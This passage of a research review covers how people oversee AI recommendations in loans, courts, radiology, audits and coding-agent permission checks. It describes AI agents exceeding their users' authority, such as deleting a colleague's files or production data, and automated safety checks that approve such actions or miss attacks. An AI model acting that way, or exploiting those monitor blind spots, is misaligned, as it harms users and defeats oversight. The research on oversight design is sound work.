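The effect seems to have come from knowing that everyone in the room would soon see a number summarising the borrower's risk. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that a score makes it more embarrassing to refer an easy case to the boss. It could also expose an officer who exaggerates how creditworthy a friend is. The scores did not affect anyone's pay, and nobody outside the committee could see the interim decision, so the pressure probably came from the other members, who included the officer's own manager.

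Scores can also give people an excuse. A committee member may approve a doubtful loan more readily if she can point to a good score if the borrower defaults. Or she may ignore what she knows about a business because it conflicts with the score. Paravisini and Schoar raise both possibilities and cannot identify the exact mechanism, but nothing in the default rates suggests that committees ignored useful knowledge.

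The results from the delayed arm could have another explanation. The interim decision was not binding, so committees may have found it easier to approve provisionally and then kept that decision. To rule this out, the trial would have needed a fourth group that made an interim decision but received no score afterward. Incentives remain the more natural explanation, since committees that saw the score first and made only one decision also decided more cases.

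These incentives may be weaker for someone who approves requests alone, such as a finance reviewer. At BancaMia, the person who had visited the business sat with people who could question him, and they all saw the same score. The score also left the committee more to work out than a verdict of "approve" with a paragraph of reasons would. It estimated the risk of default but not how much to lend, and in the score-later group the committees changed the requested amount in 82% of cases before they saw the score. The Colorado trial also combined a simple statistical score with group discussion, so neither trial shows what happens when one person receives a complete answer.

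### What a benchmark rewards

A company could try to recreate BancaMia's incentives by using the AI's recommendation as a benchmark. A manager might list the suppliers that the finance reviewer approved despite a poor score and ask her to explain each one. If she expects those questions, she has a reason to read the file before approving a supplier. That reason is strongest if the company shows her the recommendation only after she decides, because otherwise she can match the benchmark by copying it.

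Professional sport offers a large-scale test because cameras record the right answer to every call and officials decide without seeing it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' calls before and after players could challenge them using the camera system Hawk-Eye. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review. The difference was not statistically significant, but officials did not appear to become careless when a machine could correct them.

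But they made different mistakes. The share of balls wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points among those that landed up to 20 mm out, while the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points among those that landed up to 20 mm in. Almog and colleagues attribute this to what happens after a successful challenge. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because these cause them more trouble. The call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

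An approver could respond the same way. If her manager asks only about approvals of requests that the AI scored badly, she can stay out of trouble by rejecting those requests or sending them back. She has no new reason to look harder at requests the AI scored well.

Research on baseball umpires also suggests that people can move closer to a benchmark without becoming much better at the underlying judgement. In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let players appeal an umpire's ball or strike call to an automated system. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that umpires' calls moved towards the automated strike zone, while the consistency of their calls largely continued its earlier trend. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted similar calls, but the change did not reliably last until the next game. The league also redefined the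 strike zone that year, which may account for some of the shift towards the automated zone.

People can follow good AI advice less when an evaluator sees how often they adopt it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with an AI's help, and offered the best of them a better-paid second job. Some learned that the evaluator would see how often they changed their answer to match the AI's. They switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. They also spent about 10% longer on their initial answers, but their final accuracy was lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

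The freelancers knew that the evaluator was supposed to judge them only on their likely accuracy, but they still feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. The fear had some basis, because when Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. So a manager who monitors how often approvers agree with the AI may get longer reviews and more overrides, but worse decisions. Measuring whether decisions turned out to be right avoids this problem, though it takes longer and costs more.

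### A second opinion on default judgments

If someone who is sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff must check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County manually reviews as many as 30,000 such requests a year, at about four minutes each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed corrections before being granted.

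They then built an assistant around a large language model. For each of seven requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. To test it, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. The analysis compared 204 case reviews done with the assistant and 204 done without it. The correct answers came from a majority vote of three trained annotators.

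Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about 26% less time. The next table shows their accuracy on each requirement and how many of the faulty items they caught. The fault counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Faults caught without AI | Faults caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
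| Last payment date proven and within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance proven at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's last known address proven | 85% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Ownership of the debt traced | 88% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | No faults | No faults |
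| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | No faults | No faults |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Only the first three gains in accuracy are statistically significant. Most of the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students without the AI wrongly rejected about 145 sound items and missed 22 faults, while students with it wrongly rejected about 77 and missed 14. Avoiding false alarms is valuable because each one delays a legitimate claim, but it is a different benefit from catching more faults.

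The two benefits don't always occur together. For the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points although the students caught one fewer fault. One case proves nothing about the assistant, but it shows that average accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls. For the amount requested, accuracy barely changed because the students caught six more faults but also raised about five more false alarms.

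The students corrected most of the AI's wrong recommendations. For several requirements, however, they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right. Worledge and colleagues call this a small but persistent tendency to over-rely on the AI. Based on its accuracy rates, the AI was wrong in about 100 of roughly 1,430 recommendations, while the students using it made about 90 errors. Since they corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes, they accepted fewer than about 50, so around 40 or more of their errors must have come from overriding correct advice.

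The quotations probably helped, because students could check a payment date much faster than they could find it in a 55-page file. But the participants were new to the work and used the assistant for only one session, so the study cannot show whether court staff would still open the quoted pages after months of mostly correct advice. The website also counted any item left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have lowered the catch rate of the unaided students, who worked more slowly. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

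### Faults that the AI misses

An approver's overall catch rate can also rise while she becomes much worse at finding the faults that the AI misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 supplier requests are faulty, and an approver working alone catches 30 of them, or 60%. An AI flags 40 of the 50. With its help, she catches 40, or 80%, including 38 of the faults it flagged but only 2 of the 10 it missed.

| Faulty requests | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
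|---|---|---|
| 40 that the AI flags | 24 | 38 |
| 10 that the AI misses | 6 | 2 |
| All 50 | 30 (60%) | 40 (80%) |

The company is better off than when she worked alone. But it would also stop 40 faulty requests if it had no human reviewer and rejected everything the AI flagged. In this example, she helps only by approving sound requests that the AI flagged by mistake. The outcome would be different if she were suspicious of the AI's approvals. Some second readers have corrected AI errors more often than human errors.

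Neither trial of risk scores measured this. BancaMia's committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, partly because loan officers had already screened out weak applicants, and the bank's main concern was that the committees referred too many cases. Comparing approvers with a benchmark doesn't reveal the problem either, because when the AI and the reviewer both approve a fraudulent supplier, the manager sees two matching decisions and has no reason to ask about them.

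## The view that routine approvals should pass to automated checks

If an approver accepts everything the AI approves, her step delays requests without stopping any faults the software missed. Some researchers and software companies therefore favour selective automation, in which an automated check decides routine cases and people decide the few that need judgement. At the payroll company, software might renew a stationery supplier without human approval, but refer a new supplier that will hold salary data to the security reviewer.

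Companies that sell coding agents have put this into practice. Their agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and by default they used to ask the user for permission repeatedly. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, warn that after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar check, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers to its agent Claude Code.

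### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A language model judges the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring on the side of blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that this first pass would block. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

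To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%) and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

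| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Adding a tester's approval after the check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

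The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, which researchers have also studied in code review. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue is also only part of why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

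Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model checked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

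Anthropic sells the product that did well in these tests. The testers were also working outside their own projects, where a bad command would have done them little harm, and a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to look. The testers saw the agent's request with no recommendation attached, so the experiment can't show whether a verdict of "safe" would have lowered their catch rate further or a warning would have raised it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for confirmation do not keep people safe. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

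### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Neither rate measures how often users catch faults, since most prompts are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers a different approach. Still, users are unlikely to reject that many plans without reading them.

A plan describes the work in ordinary language and reaches the user while it is still easy to change. She asked for the work, so she probably has an opinion about how to do it. A permission prompt may be the sixtieth of the day, and it often shows a command whose effects she can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows whatever the script contains. The contrast suggests that people read an approval request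 when they understand what they are approving and their answer can improve the result. In the supplier chain, the finance director may closely read the proposal to buy payroll software and then click through twelve certificate renewals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives to yes-or-no approval.

By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had already written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. The automated check replaces very little human review for these users, but Anthropic concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

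### Whether people read what is left

Automating routine approvals is supposed to make reviewers look more carefully at the remaining cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets three hundred and clicks through them all, including a malicious one. But its results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

The best direct evidence is a small experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let 8 routine actions through and left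 participants to decide the other 10, which included all 7 that overstepped.

The second group had far fewer prompts to answer but was no stricter. Its members approved 46% of the overstepping actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since most people in both groups were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Without that action, the rates are 40% and 32%. The experiment shows that people don't automatically become careful when software sends them only the doubtful cases. However, a session of 18 prompts is too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit for someone who would otherwise answer hundreds.

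In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action stopped about 60% of the overstepping ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Some approvers do scrutinize requests, so a company would have to test its own before concluding that they approve by reflex.

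A third group in the experiment set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. If a company lets approvers decide which of their own cases are routine, they may also hand over very little to automated checks.

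### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a method for deciding which cases people should keep, and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. With each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o was a leading language model in 2024. Participants could also search the web, which the AI could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accuracy improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

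The researchers first calibrated the AI's probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true really were true. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability

max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

*V*(*x*) is the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing *x*, which Agarwal and colleagues estimated from 45,030 judgements by 1,501 people. The AI should decide a case when max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide it when *V*(*x*) is greater.

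| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | A person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. A rational person would never do worse, because she could always copy the AI's answer. These participants gave too much weight to their own information. Of the statements they declared definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting distrust of the AI.

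Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds. So when the AI was confident, they checked less but still followed its prediction less often than they should have. Approvers may differ, since an earlier study found that professional radiologists distrusted the AI but were not overconfident.

The method can predict the results of many designs from one experiment because it assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. This assumption might fail if, for instance, people behaved differently once the AI had taken away the easy cases. The researchers therefore tested five designs on new participants, and all five results were within 1.6 points of the predictions. Another design, not included in the table, showed people only three levels of probability and did about as well as showing the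 exact figure.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability helped when they decided every case. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, showing them the probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI's confidence was low in those remaining cases, so its probability gave people little useful information. Even a statistical model that combined each person's estimate with the AI's reached only 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two would have gained little.

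Selective automation also saved time. Across all statements, people spent an average of about 20 seconds on each, compared with 45 when they decided every case with the AI's help.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. By itself, it classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of cases between people and the AI would leave people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only about 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. If people decided every case with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's in 2024. If that assumption holds, requiring a person to approve everything sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves.

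### When a wrong approval costs more than a wrong rejection

In the fact-checking experiment, both kinds of mistake counted equally. In a sign-off chain, approving a fraudulent supplier can cost far more than holding up an honest one, so the AI may have to be much more confident before it decides alone.

The effort model used earlier gives a rough threshold for referring a request to a person, if the company's loss replaces the approver's. If a review costs $20 and finds 60% of faults, the company should refer a large purchase, where a missed fault would cost $50,000, when the chance of a fault is above about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. For a small purchase, where a missed fault would cost $500, the threshold is about 6.7%, or 1 in 15. An AI that estimates a 1% chance of a fault in each could approve the small purchase by itself but should send the large one to a person.

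Anthropic gives similar advice but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its experiment, however, reviewers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate they would offer little protection, so this recommendation helps only if people review much more carefully when the stakes are high. The rejection rate for plans suggests they might.

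### Rules that nobody wrote down

One objection to selective automation is that automated checks can approve actions they should block. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the check approves. Overall, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Claude Code's check had the lowest rate but still approved 13 of 24 such actions, a much worse result than in Anthropic's test with clearly dangerous commands.

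Of the 143 actions that overstepped, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not reliably help. Adding a sentence that stated the limits cut the share of wrong approvals to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none tried to overstep.

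Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own check. In most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that exceeded their instructions while staying inside the permitted workspace.

In a supplier chain, an automated check might approve a company owned by the purchasing manager's brother because no written rule mentions relatives. A reviewer who knows the family could stop the request, if she reads the file. Defenders of automation can answer that the company should add a rule about relatives, which the software would then apply to every request. But the rules that Yang and colleagues added were complete because they came from the answer key. Real policies have gaps because the people who write them can't foresee every case. Even with the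 rules stated, Codex's check in one run approved 16 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because the damage seemed small or reversible.

A check can also miss harm that it cannot detect from the text of a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system first runs the command in an isolated copy, applies the check to the results, and undoes the changes if they fail. This led to fewer harmful outcomes than judging the text alone. Checking effects instead of descriptions would also help in procurement, where a one-cent test payment, for example, can show whose name is on a supplier's bank account.

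Developers can repair a blind spot in an automated check for all users at once, which is faster than retraining a thousand approvers. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with artificial examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Until a blind spot is repaired, though, all users share it. A forged certificate that the software accepts at one company can be used again at every other company with the same software, whereas human reviewers differ in what they notice.

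### Harms too rare to count

Deciding what to automate requires an estimate of how often the check fails, but serious faults are rare, which makes that estimate uncertain. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions its agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any harm that nobody noticed.

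A company would need about 4,500 thorough checks that find no faults to confirm that automatically approved requests stay below the threshold of 1 in 1,500 for large purchases. That is three times as many as it would need for the 0.2% fault rate in the effort model.

This objection also applies to human approvers, and few companies know what share of faults their approvers catch. Software is easier to test because it can process thousands of planted faults without the fatigue or boredom that would affect a person's results. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Such tests precisely measure performance only on the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant. Where a single missed fault could be ruinous, a company has good reason to keep a person involved, however confident the AI is, as long as that person actually checks.

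### Decisions owed to a person

Some people would object to selective automation even if the software made fewer mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make the final decision in many settings, and they also calculated the best design in which people make every final decision. That design shows people the AI's probability in every case, and in their experiment it was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than selective automation.

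Keeping a human approver may be worth a small loss of accuracy. Someone whose loan application is rejected may want to explain a bad year to a person who can understand it, change the decision and answer for it. She could reasonably prefer this to a slightly more accurate system that doesn't offer it. The system's average accuracy doesn't resolve her complaint, because she wants her own case considered.

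Defenders of automation can reply that a reflexive sign-off doesn't give the applicant human consideration either, and some regulators share this doubt. An officer who confirms the software's rejection in four seconds has put a name on the applicant's letter without judging her case. Time saved on routine cases could go toward a proper hearing when someone contests a refusal.

This reply works best when the software can approve requests but not reject them. An applicant who gets her loan at once has little reason to demand that a person approve it. In Microsoft's expense example, the AI can also reject a claim, which ends the process before any manager sees it. The person with the most at stake also isn't always the one who made the request. A drug maker welcomes quick approval of its batch, but the patients who will take the medicine have a stronger claim to a careful human check, and they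 have no part in the process.

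## Whether approvers check less: controlled experiments

The three views differ on what approvers do after seeing a recommendation. Controlled experiments can test this because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In the standard design, one group judges a set of cases with a recommendation for each, some of them deliberately wrong, and a second group judges the same cases without recommendations. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a clear difference in decisions or checking must come from the recommendations.

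The second group matters because people also make mistakes on their own. Suppose 30% of finance reviewers would approve a certain bad supplier unaided, and 50% would approve it when an AI recommends it. Half of the reviewers agree with the wrong advice, but it changes the outcome for only 20 in 100. Some researchers instead have each person judge the cases twice, with and without the AI, several weeks apart. Others give everyone the same advice and vary only whether they say it comes from a machine or a person. This measures trust in machines, but not the effect of having advice at all.

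Three outcomes are easy to confuse in these experiments. Approvers may check less, by spending less time on a case or looking at less of the evidence. They may agree with the AI more often than they would have by chance or by their own judgement. They may make worse decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. A security reviewer whose AI quotes the right clause may finish in half the time and decide just as well. If the AI is more accurate than she is, agreeing with it more often will improve her decisions. She may study a file for an hour and still abandon her own findings for the AI's wrong verdict.

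### Verifying figures from emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to document approval. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks. Each screen showed a table from a company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from the table. Participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. A security reviewer does much the same when she compares an AI's summary of an auditor's report with the report itself.

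The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, modelling the errors on those that language models make with such tables. Experts had already established the right answers. Each participant judged ten tables, but only the last seven counted. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure, so accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every figure 57%. Average accuracy was about 67%.

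Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task:

| What varied | First version | Second version | Effect of the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Mark it as incorrect | Also type in the correct value | Fewer rejections of both wrong and right figures |
| The first three figures | All right | All wrong | No clear effect on the next seven |
| Pay | £1.95 | £1.95, plus £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

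Having to type in the correct value is like having to give a reason for declining a supplier, as ServiceNow's tool requires. Participants who had to type in the value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

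Beck and colleagues describe the drop in rejections as reduced engagement. It could equally mean that participants checked just as carefully but wanted to be surer before they rejected anything. The effort model predicts this, since making rejection take extra effort mainly affects what an approver does with a mild suspicion. Fewer rejections may still be bad for a company, because accepting a false bank account number usually costs much more than querying a real one.

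The bonus was worth an average of only 7.5 pence to each person who could win it, so its failure is weak evidence about larger incentives at work. More surprisingly, it made no measurable difference whether the first three figures were all wrong, which should have put people on their guard, or all correct, which should have reassured them. Complacency may take a much longer run of good advice to develop.

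Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. These results do not prove that making approvers more sceptical would make them more accurate, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

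The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. In one table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. A reviewer might notice that a supplier's certificate has expired, but not that it covers the wrong part of the supplier's business. Asking her to try harder would not help much if she doesn't know what the certificate should cover.

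Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have sped up because they had practiced or because they had become less careful. They spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy until the analysis accounted for other differences, after which slower participants were found to catch more errors.

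Every participant saw a figure from the supposed AI, so the experiment tests what influences reviewers who already have a recommendation. It does not show whether people would have checked more, or caught more errors, if they had extracted the figures themselves.

### Radiologists with different levels of experience

Experiments in radiology have tested how wrong advice affects professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a well-known one from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

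| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and right suggestions raised it by about 20. Even so, radiologists with years of practice gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

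In a later study, AI did not sway the experts at all. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI's markings and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. The first two rows of the table give the share of these false alarms that radiologists rated as certainly not aneurysms.

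| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed with certainty, without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Dismissed with certainty, with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Average reading time, without AI | 228 seconds | 157 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Average reading time, with AI | 164 seconds | 126 seconds | 118 seconds |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant. With the AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 false alarms, up from 9. All three groups read 19% to 28% faster, but the very experienced readers judged the false alarms as well as before. They may have spent less time searching for suspicious spots and still examined each one properly.

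The beginners found every real aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it, but they also raised more false alarms. An employer would need to measure both kinds of error to judge whether the AI had made them better or worse.

Experience gave some protection in both studies, as it did across the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, but the amount varied. This may be because a radiologist can check a marked blood vessel by following it through the scan, whereas a suspicion rating is a judgement with less to check it against. The difference may also be chance, since the aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers.

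If experience protects approvers, it is probably experience with the kind of evidence under review. A procurement director with 25 years in purchasing may be a beginner at reading penetration tests. Her seniority would then do little to protect against a wrong verdict on the payroll supplier's security, even though she signs last.

Short courses may not stop people from being misled by AI errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training reduced the effect.

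An AI can also mislead approvers when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reports, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study is small, but an approver who sees "no issues found" is in a similar position. In the aneurysm study, many readers said they worried little about aneurysms the AI might have missed, because they assumed its makers had designed it to miss very few.

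### Auditors who discount the AI

Some professionals trust AI too little. Auditors' work resembles an approver's because a client's managers prepare an estimate and the auditor decides whether to accept it. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested how auditors respond when their firm's own AI contradicts the managers. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports results from 170 senior auditors at the four largest accounting firms.

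The auditors read about a bank that seemed to have set aside too little money for bad loans. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Half of the auditors read that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and half that it came from its AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and both groups rated its source as credible. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property behind its loans using a uniform procedure based on market data or the judgement of its loan officers.

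| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, human specialists' evidence | Average correction, AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform procedure | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. The auditors discounted the AI when the client's method looked orderly, although the bank's figures and its opportunities to bias them were the same in both versions. The contrast between the two rows is significant only when 29 of the 199 auditors, who misremembered details of the case, are excluded. Only 4% of the auditors had ever used AI in an audit, so the results may partly reflect inexperience with the technology.

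A more recent study, *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), suggests a motive. Experienced auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skills, then judged a client's overly optimistic assumption with the help of a specialist, who always warned that it was too optimistic. Those who had written about their weakest skills, often data analytics and IT, discounted the warning when the specialist relied heavily on AI, but those who had written about their strengths did not. A second experiment, also described in *Study* (Moone, 2026), added a neutral group who wrote about their commute. The auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

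Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors reject AI-based advice to protect their self-regard. Another explanation is that the exercise reminded auditors how little they know about data analytics, and they reasonably hesitated to rely on evidence they could not evaluate. The specialist's advice was good in this case, but the auditors' caution might have helped them if the advice had been bad.

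In both audit studies, auditors who distrusted the AI were easier on the client, because the objection came from the AI. Similarly, if an AI recommends rejecting the payroll supplier, the finance reviewer could dismiss it as "just the computer" and approve the request, perhaps without opening the file. Her override would look like independent judgement in the records, even though she had deferred to the maker instead of the AI.

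Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An approver could make the second mistake too. If she and an AI have both read the same misleading bank statement, their agreement is weaker evidence than she may think.

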